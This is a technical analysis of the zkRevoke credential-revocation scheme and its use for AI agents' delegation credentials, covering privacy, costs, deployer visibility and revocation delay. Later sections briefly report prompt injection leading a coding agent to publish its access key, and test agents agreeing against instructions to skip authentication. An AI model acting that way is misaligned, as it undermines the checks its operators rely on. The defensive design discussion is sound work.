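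A real hash is impractical to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy function that adds the day to the seed, squares the result, divides by 9,973 and keeps the remainder. The function is insecure because it is easy to reverse, but the scheme uses it in the same way as a real hash. If Bob's seed is 4,127, then on day 9 the sum is 4,136, its square is 17,106,496 and the remainder is 2,801.

| Day | Bob's token | Does the company have it? | Is it in the blacklist? | What the company learns |
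|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2,801 | Yes | No | The ID is valid |
| 10 | 1,101 | Yes | No, because the list dates from that morning | The ID appears valid all day |
| 11 | 9,376 | Yes | Yes | The employer has revoked the ID |
| 27 | 2,426 | No | Yes | Nothing |

On day 27, the public list contains the number 2,426 along with the tokens of everyone else whose ID the employer has revoked. The company cannot recognise the number. Its check fails at an earlier step because the presentation does not cover day 27, and it would fail in the same way if Bob still had his job.

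In this case the company probably already knows, since it could have checked on day 11. The protection matters when the change comes after the verification period. If the employer had revoked the ID on day 40 instead, the company could not have found out from the blacklist.

Under the first version's formal definition, the period in a case like this would run to day 27, a day longer than the holder supplies tokens for. The published definition corrects this.

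The verification period limits which days the company can check, but the company can run those checks at any time. Blockchains keep their history, so on day 200 the company could still retrieve the list for day 11 and find Bob's token in it. Bob also cannot take back tokens he has already sent. Because the list is public, the company could give its remaining tokens to someone else, who could then watch Bob's status until day 26.

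### What the security proof covers

Manimaran and colleagues prove three properties, including completeness and soundness. Completeness means that a verifier accepts a proper presentation of a valid credential. Soundness means that it rejects a presentation that is false, out of date or made from a revoked or expired credential. Both hold except with a negligible probability, one that shrinks extremely fast as the seeds and keys get longer.

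They define untraceability through a game between an attacker and a referee, and believe they are the first to define it formally. The attacker prepares by collecting credentials of its own, having them revoked, studying the refreshed blacklists and requesting presentations from honest holders. The referee then takes two credentials that the attacker has never seen and makes a presentation from each. After both verification periods end, the referee tosses a coin to decide which credential to revoke, and refreshes the blacklist. The attacker gets both presentations and the new blacklist, and has to name the revoked credential. The scheme is untraceable if no attacker with realistic computing power can do more than negligibly better than guessing, which succeeds half the time.

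An attacker could try to recover the seed from an old token, extract it from a proof, or find a relation between an old token and a new one. The theorem assumes that the proofs reveal nothing and that the hash is hard to reverse. These assumptions address the first two attacks but do not quite rule out the third. A hash function that copied part of the seed into every output could still be hard to reverse, yet all of Bob's tokens would share a recognisable piece. The proof sketch also relies on the hash's outputs looking random, which would rule out such a relation. Designers of hash functions aim for that property anyway, so its absence from the theorem's stated assumptions probably does not allow an attack.

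The game also leaves out the length of the list. The referee revokes exactly one credential whichever way the coin lands, so counting tokens cannot help the attacker, but in practice it might. If a company knows that Bob planned to resign at the end of the month, and his small employer's list grows by one token on the first, the company can guess that the new token is for Bob's credential. Vitenberg counts an issuer's revocation rate as confidential information, but zkRevoke publishes the number of revoked credentials every epoch. Hoops and colleagues pad their list to hide this number, and Rometsch and colleagues also designed UPPR to hide it.

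zkRevoke could probably do the same at little cost. Its genuine tokens change every epoch and look random, so an issuer could mix in random numbers that nobody could tell apart from them. An employer with 1,000 agents could publish exactly 1,000 entries every day, however many agents it had revoked. At 32 bytes each, the list would take up 32 kilobytes.

Manimaran and colleagues offer only an informal argument for unobservable verification. They argue that the issuer learns nothing from a check, because it publishes its list in a registry that anyone can read without logging in, and nothing in the registry identifies a credential. Whether this is true depends on how the registry works.

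### Measured costs

To measure performance, Manimaran and colleagues modelled employee IDs like Bob's. They found no data on how people use such IDs, so they borrowed most of their figures from studies of similar systems. The issuer in their model has signed a million credentials, each valid for a year, and refreshes its list daily. It revokes between 1 and 15 per cent of them over the year. Verification periods range from one to 60 days. They ran the tests on a desktop computer with a 12-core Apple M4 Pro processor.

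In the comparison between zkRevoke and IRMA, an IRMA holder has to update a witness and send a new proof every day. IRMA's issuer normally repeats all its earlier revocation data in each broadcast so that holders who have been offline can catch up. The lower traffic figure for IRMA in the table comes from a variant that sends each piece of data only once.

| Cost | zkRevoke | IRMA |
|---|---|---|
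| Holder's traffic for 26 daily epochs | About 4 KB | About 85 KB, or 415 KB with repeated broadcasts |
| Size of one proof | 164 bytes | 1,831 bytes |
| Holder's computing time for one epoch | 32 milliseconds | 8 milliseconds |
| Proof parameters or public key | At least 88 KB | 2.5 KB |
| Data kept in the registry | Grows with the number of revoked credentials | Constant |

Much of the saving in traffic comes from smaller proofs. Twenty-six zkRevoke proofs total 4,264 bytes, while 26 IRMA proofs total about 48 kilobytes. The remaining 37 kilobytes or so in IRMA's lower figure are witness updates, which zkRevoke does not need.

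However, the 4 kilobytes cover only the proofs. The 26 tokens add 832 bytes, and the holder must also receive the proof parameters once, which takes at least 88 kilobytes. A holder who used the credential for only one 26-day presentation would save nothing compared with the IRMA variant that uses less data, but the advantage grows with every further presentation.

IRMA is faster for the holder when the issuer revokes few credentials. It makes a proof about ten times as fast as zkRevoke, and witness updates take up about 70 per cent of its 8 milliseconds. IRMA slows down as the revocation rate rises because each holder has more updates to process. The revocation rate doesn't affect the holder's time in zkRevoke, which is 32 milliseconds per epoch, so a 26-day presentation would take Bob's device about 0.8 seconds. zkRevoke is faster for the verifier, at roughly 0.7 milliseconds per proof,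 about a sixth of IRMA's time.

The issuer also does more computing with zkRevoke. Every day it has to calculate a new token for every revoked credential, which takes three times as long as updating IRMA's accumulator by day 201 and five times as long by day 301. It sends much less data than an IRMA issuer, which has to send updates to a million holders. But if the IRMA issuer puts its updates in a public registry instead, as AnonCreds does, it sends less data than zkRevoke's issuer, because it adds only the new revocations while zkRevoke replaces the whole list.

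This shifts some of the holder's work to verifiers, who have to download that list. The list reaches 320 kilobytes by the end of the year if 1 per cent of the million credentials are revoked, and 4.8 megabytes if 15 per cent are. Even at the 1 per cent rate, a company that checked one applicant's ID every day for the last 26 days of the year would download about 8 megabytes. A large verifier can use the same download for all its customers, so the burden falls mainly on small verifiers. For the employer with 1,000 agents, the list would never exceed 32 kilobytes.

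Storing the list on a blockchain may cost more than transmitting it. Ethereum measures work in units called gas and limits each transaction to 30 million. Manimaran and colleagues write that about 1,200 tokens fit within this limit, but their cost table lists only 5.3 million gas for 10,000 tokens. The two figures can't both describe the same kind of storage. The employer's 1,000 tokens would fit under either figure, but an issuer with a million credentials would need to know which is right.

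It could also avoid the problem by using one of the paper's extensions, in which the issuer keeps the list in an ordinary database and puts only a hash of it on the blockchain. Verifiers then download the list from the database and compare its hash with the published one, which takes microseconds.

Another extension covers several tokens with a single proof. About 86 per cent of the computation for a one-token proof goes into checking the issuer's signature, and a combined proof includes that check only once. Each extra token therefore adds only about 7 per cent of the one-token computation. With four tokens to a proof, Bob would need seven proofs for 26 days and would fill the two spare places by repeating his last token. When more than 5 per cent of credentials are revoked, this version of zkRevoke takes the holder less time than IRMA.

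During setup, the issuer has to choose a single number of tokens per proof for all its credentials. A large number suits long verification periods but makes a one-day presentation wasteful, since the holder has to fill every place in the proof. It also enlarges the parameters that everyone downloads.

### Presentations that services can link

A credential has the same token for a given epoch, whoever receives it. Suppose one of the employer's agents gives a hotel its tokens for days 1 to 26 and then gives a clinic its token for day 20. If the hotel and the clinic compare records, they will find the same token for day 20 and know they dealt with the same agent. Herbke, Rieder and colleagues (2026) note in *ShadowPath* that zkRevoke's tokens link presentations whose periods overlap, and that untraceability applies only afterwards.

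Manimaran and colleagues do not present unlinkability as a goal of the basic scheme. The first version of their paper listed colluding verifiers as possible attackers. The published version instead addresses them in an optional extension that gives each credential several seeds. The agent uses one seed for the hotel and another for the clinic, so the tokens differ even on the same day. To revoke the credential, the issuer must publish a token for every seed.

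The number of seeds an agent needs depends on how many of its presentations overlap. At five purchases a day, each with a one-day verification period, five seeds are enough. If every seller received 26 days, up to 130 presentations would overlap, so the agent would need 130 seeds. Revoking all 1,000 agents would then put 130,000 tokens in the list, or about 4.2 megabytes. Short verification periods therefore keep the list smaller as well as being more private. Even with extra seeds, if a hotel and a clinic see their different tokens enter the list on the same morning, they may suspect that the tokens belong to the same agent, especially if the employer rarely revokes anyone.

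Using different tokens doesn't help if the rest of the presentation identifies the agent. In the basic scheme, the holder shows all the credential's claims. A selective-disclosure extension lets the holder replace a claim with its hash, but the hash is the same every time and so works as an identifier. The hash may also fail to hide the claim. If the claim is one of 1,000 employee numbers, a hotel that knows how the employer numbers its staff can hash all 1,000 and see which one matches. The unlinkability extension also fixes these problems, by mixing a random number into each hash and proving that the result is correct.

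Herbke and colleagues' own design, ShadowPath, uses no tokens. The holder downloads shared data about revoked credentials and proves, with fresh randomness each time, that its credential is not among them. Two such proofs should not reveal whether they came from the same credential, but this depends on an assumption about the hash function that Herbke and colleagues have not proved.

In their tests with a modified European wallet on an iPhone 13 Pro, the median time from the verifier's request to its decision was 2.3 seconds. However, the holder must keep its revocation data up to date and make a new proof for every check. This may be the better choice for a single purchase, but a company that needs to check Bob's ID every day for a month would lose the convenience that zkRevoke was designed to provide.

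### Assumptions about the issuer and the registry

Manimaran and colleagues assume an honest but curious issuer, which follows the protocol and passes no information about holders to verifiers but may try to learn what it can about the checks. This assumption is important because the issuer knows every seed. If an employer gave a hotel an agent's seed, the hotel could calculate the agent's tokens for every remaining day and follow its status until the credential expired.

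A clinic could also tell the employer which agent had visited. If the clinic shared a single token, the employer could hash its 1,000 seeds with that day's number and identify the agent in a fraction of a second. Unobservable verification, which keeps the employer from watching the clinic, does not prevent the clinic from sharing a token.

For the same reason, a verifier should download the whole blacklist and search it privately. If it queried the registry about one token and the registry forwarded the query, the employer could again work out which agent it concerned. Manimaran and colleagues suggest that verifiers run their own copy of the blockchain, so that nobody sees what they read. A large hotel chain might do this, but a small clinic would probably rely on someone else's server.

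Vitenberg goes further and suggests that, with open read access, even a registry colluding with the issuer could not help the issuer detect a check. The published paper rightly makes a more cautious claim, because a server that requires no login still receives the network address of whoever connects to it. If the employer moved the full list to its own database to save blockchain fees, it would see every service that downloaded the list, just as with an ordinary status list.

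Groth16 needs a trusted setup, in which someone generates the proof parameters from secret numbers and then destroys those numbers. Anyone who kept them could make convincing proofs of false statements. In zkRevoke, the issuer runs the setup. This gives a dishonest issuer little new power, since it could already sign a false credential. The greater risk is that a thief obtains the secret numbers. The thief could then pass off false credentials without the issuer's signing key, and the issuer could not revoke them in the usual way because it would not know what seeds they contained. Manimaran and colleagues chose Groth16 over proof systems without a trusted setup because those have larger proofs and take longer to verify.

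The parties' clocks must also agree to within an epoch. If the holder's clock has passed midnight and the verifier's has not, the verifier will look for a token that the presentation does not contain and refuse a valid credential. The holder can fix this by making a new presentation once the clocks agree. Much shorter epochs would make these mismatches more common and would require more tokens and proofs to cover the same number of days.

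Neither the Groth16 proofs nor the EdDSA signatures would be secure against a large quantum computer, and the main danger would be forgery. Presentations that services had already stored would probably stay untraceable. A Groth16 proof hides its secret inputs even from someone with unlimited computing power, and the tokens depend only on a hash, which quantum computers weaken much less than they weaken the signatures. Manimaran and colleagues say that both the proofs and the signatures could be replaced without much change to the rest of the design, but the replacements would be larger and slower.

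Wider adoption is also uncertain. The technical specifications of the European Digital Identity Wallet now include anonymous credentials and single out four methods for revoking them privately. *Comparing Privacy-Preserving Revocation for the EUDI Wallet* (Flamini, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) classifies all four as either accumulators or "signed-pair" schemes, so zkRevoke's blacklist of tokens is not among them. For now, an employer that chose zkRevoke would have to persuade each hotel and clinic to install software for it.

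## Who takes each role when the credential belongs to an AI agent

Bob stores his own employee ID, decides how to use it and protects his own privacy. With an assistant agent, one party stores the credential, another decides how to use it, and a third party's privacy is at stake. Who these parties are determines what the employer can learn about the agent's activity.

### Assigning the roles

The employer is the issuer. It draws a seed for each agent, signs the delegation credential and can revoke it. The hotel or clinic is the verifier. The agent combines a language model, which decides what to buy, with ordinary software that carries out the model's requests. The technical holder is a wallet program that runs on the outside provider's machines. It stores the seed and the issuer's signature and computes zkRevoke proofs from them, which a language model can't do by itself. The test agents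 in *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) also each had a digital wallet, with separate tools for signing and checking.

| | Bob's job application | Employer signs for an agent | Employee signs for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Bob's employer | The employer | The employee |
| Stores the seed and makes proofs | Bob's phone | A wallet on the provider's machines | A wallet on the provider's machines |
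| Decides when to use the credential | Bob | The language model | The language model |
| Verifier | The company he applies to | A hotel or clinic | A hotel or clinic |
| Whose privacy is at stake | Bob's | The employee's | The employee's |

zkRevoke leaves the verification period to "the holder", which for an agent could mean the model, the wallet's settings or the provider that writes them. The employee has the best claim to the decision, since a service that keeps checking learns about the employee's job. It would be tedious to decide for every train ticket, but the employee could choose defaults once, such as one day for a purchase and a month for a subscription.

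A credential also does not identify one particular running agent. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once, and that only tying a credential to particular hardware can enforce uniqueness. In zkRevoke, every copy with access to the wallet therefore has the same spending right. Revoking the credential affects all of them, because their tokens come from one seed.

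The employer needs a separate credential for each employee's agent, but many organisations don't yet issue them. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared keys. If all 1,000 agents shared one key, revoking it when one employee resigned would also cut off the other 999 agents.

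### If the employee signs the credential

In the design by South and colleagues, the user signs the delegation to the agent. The employee would then be the deployer and would have little reason to be kept from seeing the agent's activity, since most people want to know what their assistant has bought. The time limit would still be useful because it would stop a shop from finding out months later that the employee had dismissed the assistant.

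zkRevoke suits such small issuers badly, though. Its registry keeps a separate record for each issuer, which services find by the issuer's public key. If an employee has issued only one credential, the blacklist is either empty or has one entry. A hotel whose verification period ended weeks ago cannot recognise the token, but it doesn't need to, because a single entry can only mean that the employee has revoked the agent. The length of the list, which the proof of untraceability leaves out, here gives away a private person's decision.

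The employee could fix this by padding the list with a random number while the credential is valid. But every proof shows the issuer's public key, so two shops could still tell they had dealt with the same person's agent. Giving the agent several seeds would not help, because the key would stay the same.

The employee would also have to run the trusted setup and refresh the blacklist every day. Few people would do this themselves, so a company would probably do it for them and would then know the seeds.

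In the running example, the agent spends the employer's money, and a hotel has no reason to bill the employer on an employee's signature alone. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user's grant to an agent as part of the user's own authority, within limits set by the organisation. Both the employee and the employer may therefore have a reason to withdraw the grant. zkRevoke provides a revocation procedure only for the issuer, so an employee who wanted to stop the agent would have to ask the employer to revoke its credential or the provider to shut the agent down.

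*PRETTINESS* (2026), a system for managing personal attributes, instead creates two revocation tokens for each credential, one for the user and one for the issuer. Either can revoke the credential, and the issuer doesn't learn that the user has done so. An employee whose agent had begun repeatedly contacting a psychiatrist's office could withdraw its authority without explaining why to the personnel department.

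For the rest of the example, the employer remains the issuer, because it pays and needs to be able to act when somebody resigns.

### Limiting the service and blinding the deployer

The holder's time limit restricts only what a service can learn. Unobservable verification limits what the employer learns by letting services read the blacklist without the employer knowing.

Suppose that on day 3 an agent books a course of physiotherapy and gives the clinic tokens for days 3 to 30. It also pays for a hotel room and gives the hotel a token for day 3 only. The employee resigns on day 20, the employer revokes the credential that afternoon, and the new blacklist appears on day 21.

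When the clinic checks on day 21, it finds the agent's token in the list and stops accepting charges. It can also guess that the employee has left the company. The hotel has no token for day 21, so it learns nothing from the list. If the agent had given the hotel 28 tokens too, the hotel would have learned as much as the clinic. In either case, the employer doesn't learn about the bookings from these checks.

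If services had to ask the employer's server about each token, a one-day limit would still protect the employee from the hotel, but the employer would know about every booking.

An employer that only wants to avoid watching its staff may therefore not need zkRevoke. In the comparison by Manimaran and colleagues, all but one of the earlier systems already have unobservable verification, but none lets the holder set the period for checks. A status list fetched through an independent relay would also hide the checks from the employer. zkRevoke's contribution is to protect the employee from the services, which is useful when an agent leaves its credentials with dozens of them.

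The verification period determines how long the clinic can check whether the credential has been revoked. The clinic is supposed to check in every epoch in which it relies on the credential, so a 28-day period does not guarantee the agent 28 days of spending. If the agent had supplied tokens for 60 days, the clinic would still have found the revocation on day 21. By contrast, a service accepts a short-lived credential until it expires, so a longer lifetime delays the effect of a withdrawal.

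But the clinic must repeat the blacklist check. It needs to verify the proofs only once, so a careless programmer might save the result as "valid until day 30" and never check the blacklist again. The clinic would then accept a revoked agent for another ten days.

Most of the agents' purchases need only one token. If each of the 1,000 agents made five purchases a day, they would make 5,000 one-day proofs, which would take about 160 seconds on the desktop machine that Manimaran and colleagues used. If every purchase came with 26 days of tokens and a separate proof for each token, the proofs would take about 70 minutes a day. The provider could handle either load, so privacy is a better reason than computing time to prefer short periods.

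### What the employer could still find out

*BLS-MT-ZKP* (2024), a proposal for showing selected parts of a credential, separates two easily confused requirements. The first is that the issuer cannot tell when the holder has shown a credential to an honest verifier, and the second, which is stronger, is that this holds even if the verifier helps the issuer. zkRevoke aims to meet the first. Its published algorithms imply that it does not meet the second, although Manimaran and colleagues do not discuss that case.

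Since the employer knows every seed, it could calculate in advance all 90,000 tokens for its 1,000 agents over the 90 days and store them in a table of about 3 megabytes. If it later obtained the clinic's stored presentations, perhaps through a billing dispute, a court order or a data breach, it could look up each token to see which agent had dealt with the clinic and on which days the agent had let the clinic check its credential. With files from several services, it could piece together much of an employee's private life. Giving each agent several seeds would not prevent this, because the employer would know them all.

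Letting the wallet choose a secret seed would not easily remove this weakness, because the employer could not then calculate the tokens it needs to publish. An independent organisation could instead keep the seeds and publish tokens when the employer asked it to revoke a credential. The employer could then still withdraw permissions but not read the services' records. This would be an addition to zkRevoke, and it would work only if the organisation refused requests to identify tokens. An auditor might legitimately use the same ability to open records for a stated cause.

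ShadowPath, the alternative in which the holder makes a new proof for every check, has a similar weakness. Herbke and colleagues' privacy analysis does not cover cooperation between issuer and verifier, and they note that a verifier can link a credential's presentations if the issuer shares the credential's hidden identifier. Using the same formula, an issuer that obtained a stored presentation could test which of its credentials produced it.

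Often the employer wouldn't need the seeds, because a basic zkRevoke presentation shows the identifiers for the agent and the employee. Even if the wallet hides these, the expiry date is visible in every proof. This is harmless if all 1,000 credentials expire together, but an employee who joined mid-month may be identifiable by a date that nobody else has. An unusual spending limit could identify a director in the same way.

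The employer may also see the agent's activity without using the revocation system. If it hosts the agent, it controls the machines that process every request and reply. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), the deployer's software, rather than the language model, hashes each attested output and signs a record of it. The record shows which deployer released the output, which is useful after an incident. But the software has to handle an output to hash it, so an employer that ran such a system for its staff's agents could read the staff's medical bookings.

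Using an outside provider avoids this only if it doesn't give the employer an administrator's view of the agents' conversations. The provider sees everything, so the employee's privacy from the employer depends on a company that the employer chose and pays.

An employer can learn as much from payments and messages as from a log. Even if it receives only a total for each employee, it could see when the agent spent money and how much if that total updates after every purchase. A monthly total reveals less, unless the employee bought only one thing that month. The employer may also learn the clinic's name if the clinic sends its confirmation to a work email address or the agent's traffic passes through the company network. If the employer put its own logging address in the credential, services could report each purchase to it directly.

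A hotel can refuse to book the agent a room that costs more than 400 euros, but it cannot know that the agent has already spent 2,000 euros elsewhere. Only someone who sees all the payments can enforce a limit on total spending over the 90 days. If the employer does this, it learns at least the amounts. The wallet or a payment company could instead keep the running total and refuse purchases that would exceed the limit.

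The employer can also impersonate the agent, because it has a complete copy of the credential, including the seed and the signature. The published algorithms would let it make presentations that no service could distinguish from the agent's. In a dispute over a hotel bill, a valid presentation would therefore not prove that the agent had made the booking. *AgentDID* (2026) gives the agent a separate operational key for signing presentations. If the wallet generated such a key and never revealed the private half to the employer, a signature could show whether the agent had made the booking. The public half would have to stay hidden inside the zero-knowledge proof, or it would identify the agent to every service.

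### Can a misbehaving agent be the holder?

Manimaran and colleagues allow for dishonest holders, but mainly those that try to pass off a false or revoked credential. If the cryptography is sound, the proofs guard against this however clever the agent is. An agent could misbehave in other ways because its model makes a mistake or because of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the model treats as an instruction. Otsuka and colleagues note that a credential can establish what an agent is without guaranteeing how it will behave.

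If a revoked agent refused to make a presentation, a service that requires one before each purchase would turn it away. But the agent could keep using a service that checks once and then leaves it logged in. Suppose the hotel accepts a one-day presentation on day 3 and keeps the agent's session open for a month. If the employer revokes the credential on day 20, the agent can still book another room on day 25. The hotel cannot find the revocation because it has no token for that day.

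A short verification period protects Bob, but here it would let a revoked agent escape the check. The hotel must therefore refuse further access as soon as the period lapses and ask for a new presentation, because a revoked agent could not produce one that passed. A program that treated a missing token as "not in the blacklist" would let the agent in. The drawback of this rule is that a legitimate agent also loses access whenever its wallet isn't working.

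The agent could also choose too long a period. A dishonest shop might state on its website that all assistants must supply 90 days of status checks, and the model might comply. The employer could still revoke the credential, so its money would be just as safe, but the shop could follow the employee's position until the credential expired. A fixed upper limit in the wallet would prevent this more reliably than telling the model to be careful.

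A leaked seed is the most serious possibility. A thief could use it to track the agent's status, and Manimaran and colleagues warn that the thief could also impersonate the holder, so the issuer must revoke the credential. The published proof also requires the issuer's signature, but a wallet stores the seed and signature together, so a thief would probably get both.

The employer might not know that a credential had been stolen and needed revoking. If services contacted the employer's server for every check, it might notice the same credential being used in Lisbon and Helsinki within a minute. If the employer can't see the checks, it can't notice this, and a thief who spent modestly might not stand out in a monthly total. The wallet or the payment company would have to look for such patterns. This drawback of hiding checks from the employer is more serious for agents than for people, because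 software can use a stolen credential many times in a few seconds.

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 17,022 add-on skills for agents that found exploitable credential leaks in 520, or about 3 per cent. It also describes how an instruction planted in a project's documentation could lead a coding agent to publish code using the access key it held. If the agent holds a reusable key, one successful trick can give the attacker lasting access to the account.

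### Keeping the keys away from the model

The remedy is to put the seed and the signature in a wallet that the model can't read. The model sends the wallet a request for a hotel room at a certain price. The wallet checks the request against fixed rules on the kind of purchase, the price and the verification period, makes the proof and sends it to the hotel. The model gets back only the result. Zhou and Zhang call this general approach credential separation.

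*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a test of one commercial product in which the agent's code named the connection it needed and completed the call without holding a reusable credential. The paper also warns that much of the remaining risk lies in deciding which actions to allow. For example, a wallet that keeps the seed secret but approves every request would prevent theft of the credential while still letting the agent spend the whole budget on something senseless.

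Reliability is another reason to keep credentials away from the model. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues let language models direct the whole exchange of credentials, with 100 runs per model for each of two processes in which one agent issued a credential to another. Several times the models left out or misspelled a field when passing on a credential, which made it invalid. In one run, an agent failed to authenticate itself, and the two agents agreed, against their instructions, that checking only one side was enough. These were OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, and current ones would probably copy text more accurately. But a single wrong digit in a seed would make a zkRevoke proof fail, and there is little reason to risk that when ordinary software can copy the seed perfectly. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to have such software handle the credentials while the model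 still decides whether to share them.

Yu and colleagues go further with a protocol that divides the work among a requester, an authoriser and a custodian. The agent requests one precisely described operation, the user signs an approval for that operation alone, and the custodian, which holds the secret, carries it out. Even an attacker who fully controlled the agent could then only request operations. This employer would need about 5,000 approvals a day if every operation required one, and South and colleagues warn that people who see too many such prompts stop reading them. A reasonable compromise would be for the wallet to approve small purchases by rule and ask the employee about large or unusual ones.

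If the employer ran the wallet, every purchase would go through the employer. If the wallet ran on the employee's phone, the provider would not have the seed, but the agent could not make new presentations while the phone was off. Having the provider run the wallet is the most convenient choice, but the provider's staff or an intruder might be able to read the wallet's memory. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not prevent this without special hardware that shields a running program from the machine's owner.

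A separate wallet lets an agent that may misbehave use a credential without being its holder in any important sense. The agent can make bad requests within the wallet's rules, but it can't extend the verification period beyond the limit or reveal the seed. The employer can revoke the credential even if the wallet misbehaves, because the services check the blacklist themselves.

### When the deployer really learns nothing

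Even in the best case, the employer knows which agents it has authorised, which ones it has revoked and how much each employee's agent has spent. It learns nothing more about what an agent does only if all the following conditions hold. Cryptography can secure only some of them, and the others depend on contracts, software settings and people keeping their word.

- Presentations hide the agent's and the employee's identifiers, and many agents share the same expiry date and any other details that remain visible.
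- Services download the whole blacklist from a registry or relay that does not tell the employer who is reading it.
- Services don't give the employer their stored presentations, and the employer cannot obtain them in another way. Otherwise, an independent party must hold the seeds and refuse to identify tokens.
- The employer runs neither the agent nor its wallet, does not carry their traffic, and has no access to the provider's logs.
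- The employer receives only totals that cover enough purchases to hide each one, and somebody else enforces the overall spending limit.
- The credential contains no logging address that leads to the employer.
- Confirmations, refusals and complaints go to the employee or the provider. A receptionist who phones the personnel department to ask why an agent's payment failed would undo all the other precautions.

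## How long a revoked agent can go on acting

When the employer revokes an agent's credential, services keep accepting it until the change reaches them. With zkRevoke's daily epochs, that can take almost a day. An agent could make thousands of purchases in that time, while a person with a cancelled company card might make a few.

### Speed multiplied by delay

The number of calls an agent can make after a revocation is at most its call rate multiplied by the revocation delay. A call is a single request to a service, such as a search or a payment. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) gives the example of an agent that makes 100 calls a second with a credential that lasts 60 seconds. If the issuer revokes the permission just after signing the credential, the agent can still make 6,000 calls. A person making one call a second could make only 60, so a delay that nobody would notice with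 human users can be serious with agents.

An employer can use the same formula to choose a delay, dividing the number of unauthorised purchases it could tolerate by the agent's highest possible speed. The highest speed is safer to use than the usual speed because an agent that needs revoking may be acting faster than usual.

During a one-day revocation delay, the assistant agents could make far more than their usual five or so purchases. A wallet that takes 32 milliseconds to make a zkRevoke proof could support about 31 purchases a second, so limiting the damage to ten purchases would require a delay of less than a third of a second. If the wallet allowed at most one purchase a minute, a ten-minute delay would be enough. Limiting the purchase rate is much easier than speeding up revocation, and it would hardly affect an agent that buys train tickets.

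The delay can also vary with the risk of the purchase. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol for checking who may approve a transaction, limits the age of a service's saved revocation data according to the transaction's risk and allows for a live check when the risk is high enough. A hotel could then rely on an hour-old revocation list for a refundable room but fetch the latest one before accepting a nonrefundable payment of 3,000 euros. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) suggests requiring approval for each use for irreversible actions, since even a few seconds may be too long.

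### A budget of operations instead of a time limit

Parakhin proposes limiting a credential by the number of operations instead of by time. The idea comes from computer chips, where several processors keep copies of the same data and have to detect when a copy is out of date. The issuer signs a credential that is good for, say, 50 operations. After using them all, the agent has to ask for a new credential, and the issuer refuses if it has revoked the permission. If the issuer revokes the permission after the agent has used 20 operations, the agent can carry out at most 30 more, however fast it works.

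Parakhin tested the idea in 120 simulated runs, ten for each combination of four revocation methods and three scenarios. The simulation measures time in "ticks", which could represent milliseconds or seconds depending on the system. In the fastest scenario, one agent made 100 calls per tick and the issuer revoked its permission at the start.

| Method | Calls after revocation |
|---|---|
| Credential that expires after 60 ticks | 6,000 |
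| Check with the issuer every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| Revocation message that takes 5 ticks to arrive | 500 |
| Budget of 50 operations | 50 |

All ten runs gave the same results because nothing in this scenario was random. The figures show that the simulator applies the formulas, but they are not evidence about how real agents or services behave. The gap between 6,000 and 50 also depends on the settings, since a budget of 600 would have allowed 600 calls.

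In a slower scenario, ten agents handled payments, and each had an even chance of acting in any tick. A budget of 60 operations allowed an average of 32 calls after revocation, about the same as the 30 under an expiring credential and twice the 15 under revocation messages. In the third scenario, a monitor detected a burst of activity by five agents and automatically revoked their permissions. A budget of 100 operations allowed 16 further calls, compared with 11 under checks every ten ticks and 2,951 under a credential lasting 3,000 ticks. No credential exceeded its budget in any run, but a budget did not always allow the fewest calls. Its advantage is that the limit holds even if the employer has misjudged how fast the agent can act.

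A budget requires an extra trip to the issuer each time it runs out, which happens for 2 per cent of operations with a budget of 50 and 10 per cent with a budget of 10. Parakhin also acknowledges that a misbehaving agent could choose the most harmful operations available. Fifty searches are probably harmless, but 50 purchases could use up an employee's entire allowance, so purchases need a much smaller budget than searches.

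The wallet can keep count, as it can for total spending, but it must handle simultaneous requests correctly. Otherwise, two copies of an agent might both see that one purchase remains and both make it. Zhou and Zhang warn that agents can together exceed a combined limit even when each stays within its own. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) avoids this by checking the budget and reserving the operation in a single step, and proves that the total then stays within the budget even if the agent repeats requests that seem to have failed. The proof covers only one task's budget, so an agent that could split its work into ten tasks might get ten budgets.

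Each time the agent requests a new budget, the employer learns something about how busy it has been. An agent that makes five purchases a day would use up a 50-purchase budget in ten days, so an earlier request would show that it had been buying faster than usual. The wallet could hide this by collecting a small new budget every morning and discarding whatever remained from the day before.

In the anonymous electronic cash scheme described in *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* (2026), the issuer cannot link a spent token to the account that withdrew it, even if the issuer and all the shops cooperate. An employer could give each agent 50 such tokens, one for each purchase. But it could not recognise an agent's unspent tokens to cancel them individually, so a revoked agent could keep spending until they ran out. The scheme also does not let an agent pass part of its authority to another agent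 while remaining anonymous.

### zkRevoke with one-minute epochs

zkRevoke does not count operations, so the way to reduce its delay is to shorten the epoch. Manimaran and colleagues recommend epochs of minutes or hours. With one-minute epochs, the delay would be about a minute, plus the time it takes to publish and download the new list.

The following estimates extrapolate from the paper's figures. A service would need 1,440 tokens instead of one to check a credential at any time over the next 24 hours. At 164 bytes and 32 milliseconds each, the proofs would total about 236 kilobytes and take 46 seconds to compute. If the issuer has revoked 10,000 credentials, every refresh produces a 320-kilobyte list. A service that downloaded all 1,440 lists would receive about 460 megabytes a day.

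Proving several tokens at once is much less work for the holder. The largest batch that Manimaran and colleagues considered has 32 tokens, so 45 proofs would cover the day. These would total 7 kilobytes and take about 4.6 seconds to compute, if computing time grows in proportion to the size of the calculation. However, presenting only one token would then take about 100 milliseconds instead of 32.

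Batching doesn't make the blacklist smaller, but this employer's list is already short. The employer would need to publish 1,440 updates a day, which would total 46 megabytes if the list were padded to 1,000 entries to hide the number of revocations.

A one-off purchase needs only one token, however short the epoch. Short epochs mainly affect longer arrangements, such as the physiotherapy course for which the agent gave the clinic 28 days of tokens. At one token per minute, the clinic would need 40,320 tokens, and computing separate proofs for them would take over 21 minutes. It would be better for the agent to supply tokens only for the appointment times.

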